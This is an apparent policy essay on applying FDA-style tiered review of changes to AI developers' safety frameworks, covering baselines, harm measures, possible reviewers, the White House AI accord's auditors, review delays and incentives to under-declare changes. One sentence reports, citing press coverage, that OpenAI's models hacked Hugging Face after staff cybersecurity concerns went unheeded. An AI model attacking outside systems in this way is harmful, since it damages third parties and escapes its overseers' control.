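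FDA's rules on changes would work poorly in an emergency that requires an AI developer to loosen a safeguard. Suppose hackers are attacking hospitals, and a developer wants to give the hospitals' security staff a powerful model that its framework reserves for a few testers. A drug company facing a shortage can ask FDA for a faster review, but it still has to wait for approval, and the rule sets no deadline for that review. A similar wait could be too long for the hospitals, because hackers could shut one down in an afternoon.

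## What would the tiers need in order to bind AI developers?

An AI developer could sort its own revisions into tiers, but the tiers would bind it only if someone else could enforce them. FDA can enforce its tiers for drugs because it has a baseline it has accepted, a way to judge harm, the authority to refuse a change, a timetable for deciding, and a sanction if the company goes ahead anyway. Prior approval requires nearly all of these, while reporting a change afterward requires few, most of which existing laws already supply.

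| What FDA relies on | Report later | Notify first | Prior approval | Nearest AI counterpart in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted baseline | Any dated, published text | Any dated, published text | A version the reviewer has assessed | Published frameworks that no regulator has approved |
| Measure of harm | Enough to spot a change filed too low | Enough to decide whether to object | Enough to decide whether the change is acceptable | Thresholds, mostly in words |
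| Reviewer able to say no | Not needed | Needed during the wait | Needed | The company's own board or leadership |
| Deadline for the reviewer | Not needed | Essential | Useful, to protect the developer | None |
| Sanction | A fine for not reporting | Power to stop releases that rely on the change | Power to stop releases that rely on the change | Fines in California; fines and market restrictions in the EU |

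### What the higher tiers lack

If a developer only has to report a change afterward, outsiders just need to be able to compare the old text with the new. A regulator that blocks a change makes the developer keep the old clause, so it should have some reason to think that clause was good. FDA has such a reason because it reviewed the drug's original description. If a regulator adopted every developer's current framework as the baseline, a careless developer would have almost no promises to keep, even though a careful one would be held to strict promises.

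A baseline can also move without anyone editing it. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors. If a framework allows any risk no greater than a rival's, the rival can loosen that limit by dropping a safeguard, and the developer has no revision to report. A framework could avoid this by comparing new models with those on sale on a fixed date.

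To measure harm, Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing an indicator of the danger with an indicator of the safeguard. When the danger indicator reaches a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach its own. For example, a framework might require that once a model helps novices complete 30% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory task, its filters must block 99% of attempts to get that help. Lowering 99% to 95% would then clearly be a weakening, as raising the impurity limit for a drug would be.

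Developers are far from this. A company that copied the best practice of all twelve developers in the study would score 75% on risk governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting such limits. A developer can therefore borrow much of a better procedure for approving changes from its competitors, but far less of a measure of harm.

The notify-first tier most needs a deadline, so that the developer knows when it can go ahead if officials haven't replied. Thirty days seems workable. Newsday reported that an executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, and officials should usually be able to read a few changed clauses faster than they can test a model, although they may need to ask about the models the clauses cover.

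The sanction is harder to transfer. When FDA refuses a change to a drug, the company can't distribute tablets made with that change, but a change to an AI safety policy doesn't create a product that can be kept off the market. The nearest equivalent would be to keep the old clause in force until the regulator approves the new one, and to make it unlawful to release a model in breach of the old clause.

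That would work for clauses about release. A clause about training or internal use governs models that the developer may never distribute, so the regulator would need the power to stop the training or cut off staff access. A fine makes more sense for a clause about which employees can read a risk report. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model consists of, for anyone to download. No regulator could recall the downloaded copies, so it would have to refuse permission before the release.

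A weaker notify-first tier would need no reviewer. A law could require developers to publish a marked-up revision 30 days before it takes effect, so that employees, customers and officials had time to object. Developers could ignore the objections, but they could no longer release a model under a weaker rule that the public hadn't seen.

### Who could receive the filings?

| Candidate | Present powers | What it could do with a notice | What it could do with a request for approval |
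|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Receives updates from developers that signed the code; the Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model | Question the change, and warn that a model may no longer comply | Give an opinion, but no binding decision |
| California's authorities | The Attorney General can sue; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries | Compare the change with those reports | Nothing binding without a new law |
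| Company board or trust | Can approve or reject changes where the company's own rules allow it | Demand reasons from managers | Refuse |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever their contract with the company allows | Check whether the company's practice has changed too | Advise the board |

The AI Office comes closest to an outside reviewer. If it told a signatory that its revised framework fell short of the code, the signatory would have to fix the text or show compliance another way, and the Commission could fine a signatory that did neither. A negative opinion could have some of the effect of an FDA objection, although the revision would already be in force. The EU could move framework updates into the notify-first tier by asking for them 30 days before adoption instead of five business days after confirmation. It would need a new legal power to require approval, and even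 then a developer could keep a model out of Europe.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services would be a better recipient than the Attorney General. It already receives risk summaries, which GovAI describes as quarterly, and its staff could use them to notice if a developer dropped a safeguard just as the risk was rising. The Attorney General's job is to sue developers that break the law, and suing over a revision would be awkward for an Attorney General who had approved it.

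A board is the only candidate that can refuse a change today. It can also act quickly and see confidential information. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. GovAI suggested requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level.

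Few companies have promised as much. Seven of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could give a board information that doesn't come from the managers proposing the change. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about cybersecurity went unheeded at OpenAI months before its models hacked Hugging Face. A board can't act on concerns that never reach it, and it also has to look after the company's commercial interests, which may be the reason for the change.

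### The auditors promised to the White House

The newest candidates come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

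- controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies agreed on their first deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

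All of this is voluntary. Duball reported that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. But the accord includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

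An auditor could answer questions that can't be answered by comparing two texts. For example, it could ask for the minutes of Google DeepMind's three internal councils to see whether the councils lost any power when the company removed their names from its framework.

But under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls work, not whether the company has weakened them. Suppose a developer monitors all internal use of its strongest model, then monitors only half of it, but does so perfectly. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended. To prevent this, the developer could give the auditor a list of every change to its controls since the last audit, and the auditor could report on those changes too.

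The auditor's independence is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might assess controls it helped to design, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is sound. Independence would matter even more if auditors checked a developer's choice of tier, because the developer would be choosing and paying the people who decide whether its change is minor. A regulator could reduce this conflict by setting qualifications for auditors and receiving their reports directly.

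The accord may at least help to create firms that can do this work, because six large companies have now committed to using them. According to GovAI, Anthropic has argued that broader outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist to carry it out. GovAI replied that a commitment to use such organizations would encourage people to build them.

### No dissolution test for a policy

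A laboratory can measure how fast a tablet dissolves before and after a change, but it can't run a similar test when a developer changes a promise to pause. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell raised a broader version of this problem in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, which considered approval of the most advanced AI models. They thought FDA's approach would fit poorly if applied simplistically, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and the harms are too uncertain for reliable probabilities.

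The first difficulty is smaller for a safety framework, because the framework is a document with a version number. The second difficulty matters less for choosing a change's tier than for approving the change, because a reader can tell that "may pause" is weaker than "will pause" without estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

The objection is much stronger once a reviewer has to decide whether the weaker clause is acceptable. FDA can compare two tablets' dissolution scores, but a reviewer of a pause clause would have to rely on arguments about competitors, future models and untested safeguards. Two competent reviewers might well disagree, and a developer could reasonably complain that it can't predict what the reviewer will accept.

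This is a good reason to start with the lower tiers. Carpenter and Ezell expected that experience with other forms of AI regulation, along with better tests, would help with some of the difficulties. A few years of reports and notices would give regulators a record of real changes, with the developers' reasons and some evidence of what followed. FDA used past supplements this way when it eased the requirements for some categories of drug changes in 2014. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favors serious consideration of approval rules for advanced AI, recommends several steps for governments to take before applying them.

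### Would review be too slow?

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 was in force by 8 July. A regulator meeting FDA's four-month goal for brand-name drugs would have decided on version 3.0 in late June, after Anthropic had published three more versions. By then the regulator might have been assessing a policy for models that the company no longer considered its most advanced.

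However, only changes that weaken a clause would have to wait. The developer could strengthen its safeguards immediately, and it could keep training and releasing any model that satisfied the old text. The delay would hurt the developer only if the old clause blocked something it wanted to do, which is also when an outside check is most useful.

The workload would be small by FDA's standards. If twelve developers each revised their frameworks ten times a year, a regulator would receive 120 filings a year. FDA approved an average of about 770 supplements a year for the high-risk devices in the 2023 recall study alone. A small office could therefore meet a short deadline if it could hire people who understand the technology.

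The law would also have to specify what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. For a moderate change, the developer could go ahead, as a drug company can after 30 days. If the change removes a limit on dangerous models, the old clause should stay in force. Otherwise the riskiest changes would take effect whenever an overworked reviewer missed the deadline. A developer left waiting would need some way to force a decision, such as an appeal to a court.

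Emergencies need a separate rule. A developer that wanted to give a restricted model to hospitals under attack could notify the regulator and act at once, under an exception that expired after two weeks unless the regulator extended it. The law would have to define emergencies narrowly, because such exceptions can grow. GovAI recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version also applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so ordinary competition could trigger the exception. Under tiers like FDA's, widening the exception would have needed prior approval.

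### Would developers promise less at the start?

If a developer needs permission to weaken a commitment, it has a reason not to make the commitment. It could describe its plans as goals, write "may" instead of "will", or move its stricter practices into a document that the regulator doesn't treat as the baseline. Drug companies similarly held back manufacturing details because they feared FDA would treat every one as binding.

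A commitment that is hard to remove can also distort how a developer applies it. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A regulator that made the policy harder to change would strengthen that incentive. GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow.

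The regulator could reduce the risk that developers get stuck with strong promises by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify dropping a safeguard, and by keeping explanations out of the binding text, as ICH Q12 does.

These measures would help a developer that wants to make serious commitments, but they give other developers no reason to make any. A drug company can't avoid FDA's rules on changes by leaving required details out of its application, because FDA won't approve the drug without them. An AI developer with a vague framework can still release its model, and would have fewer changes to file than its more careful competitors.

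Prior approval of changes would therefore need a minimum standard for the content of frameworks. California and the EU already list topics that frameworks have to cover, but a developer can cover a topic without promising much. A regulator could base a stricter minimum on commitments that at least one developer has already made, since these are hard to dismiss as impossible. Setting that minimum would go well beyond managing changes. Without such a minimum, a regulator would do better to rely on notices and reports, which are so little work that few developers would weaken their frameworks to avoid them.

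### Would developers choose too low a tier?

The developer would initially choose the tier, and would save time by calling a change minor. The Olympus duodenoscope case shows how long a company's own judgement can go unchecked.

Outsiders can check changes to a safety framework more easily than changes to a duodenoscope. Anyone can compare two published texts in minutes, whereas a hospital can't compare the inside of a new device with the version that FDA cleared. If developers had to list every change, with the tier they chose and the reason, researchers, journalists and competitors could look for mistakes. The EU code's changelog could serve this purpose if signatories had to publish it in full.

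A regulator could also penalize developers for understating changes. If a developer failed to list a change, the regulator could move that change to the top tier and restore the old clause until it had reviewed the new one. A developer that repeatedly chose too low a tier could lose the right to use the lower tiers, as a maker of biologics can. The regulator would have to allow for honest disagreements, because a developer that feared punishment for every error would file everything for approval, making the important changes hard to find among the trivial ones.

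The public can't detect a change in practice by comparing versions of a policy if the text stays the same. A developer might switch to an easier test, read "significant help" more narrowly, or give its safety team two days to object to a release instead of ten. Employees would notice, and California's law protects some of those who report violations. An outside auditor could look for such changes by taking a few past decisions and asking staff to repeat them under current practice. If a model that needed stronger safeguards in March would no longer need them in September under the same text, the developer has made a change it should have filed.
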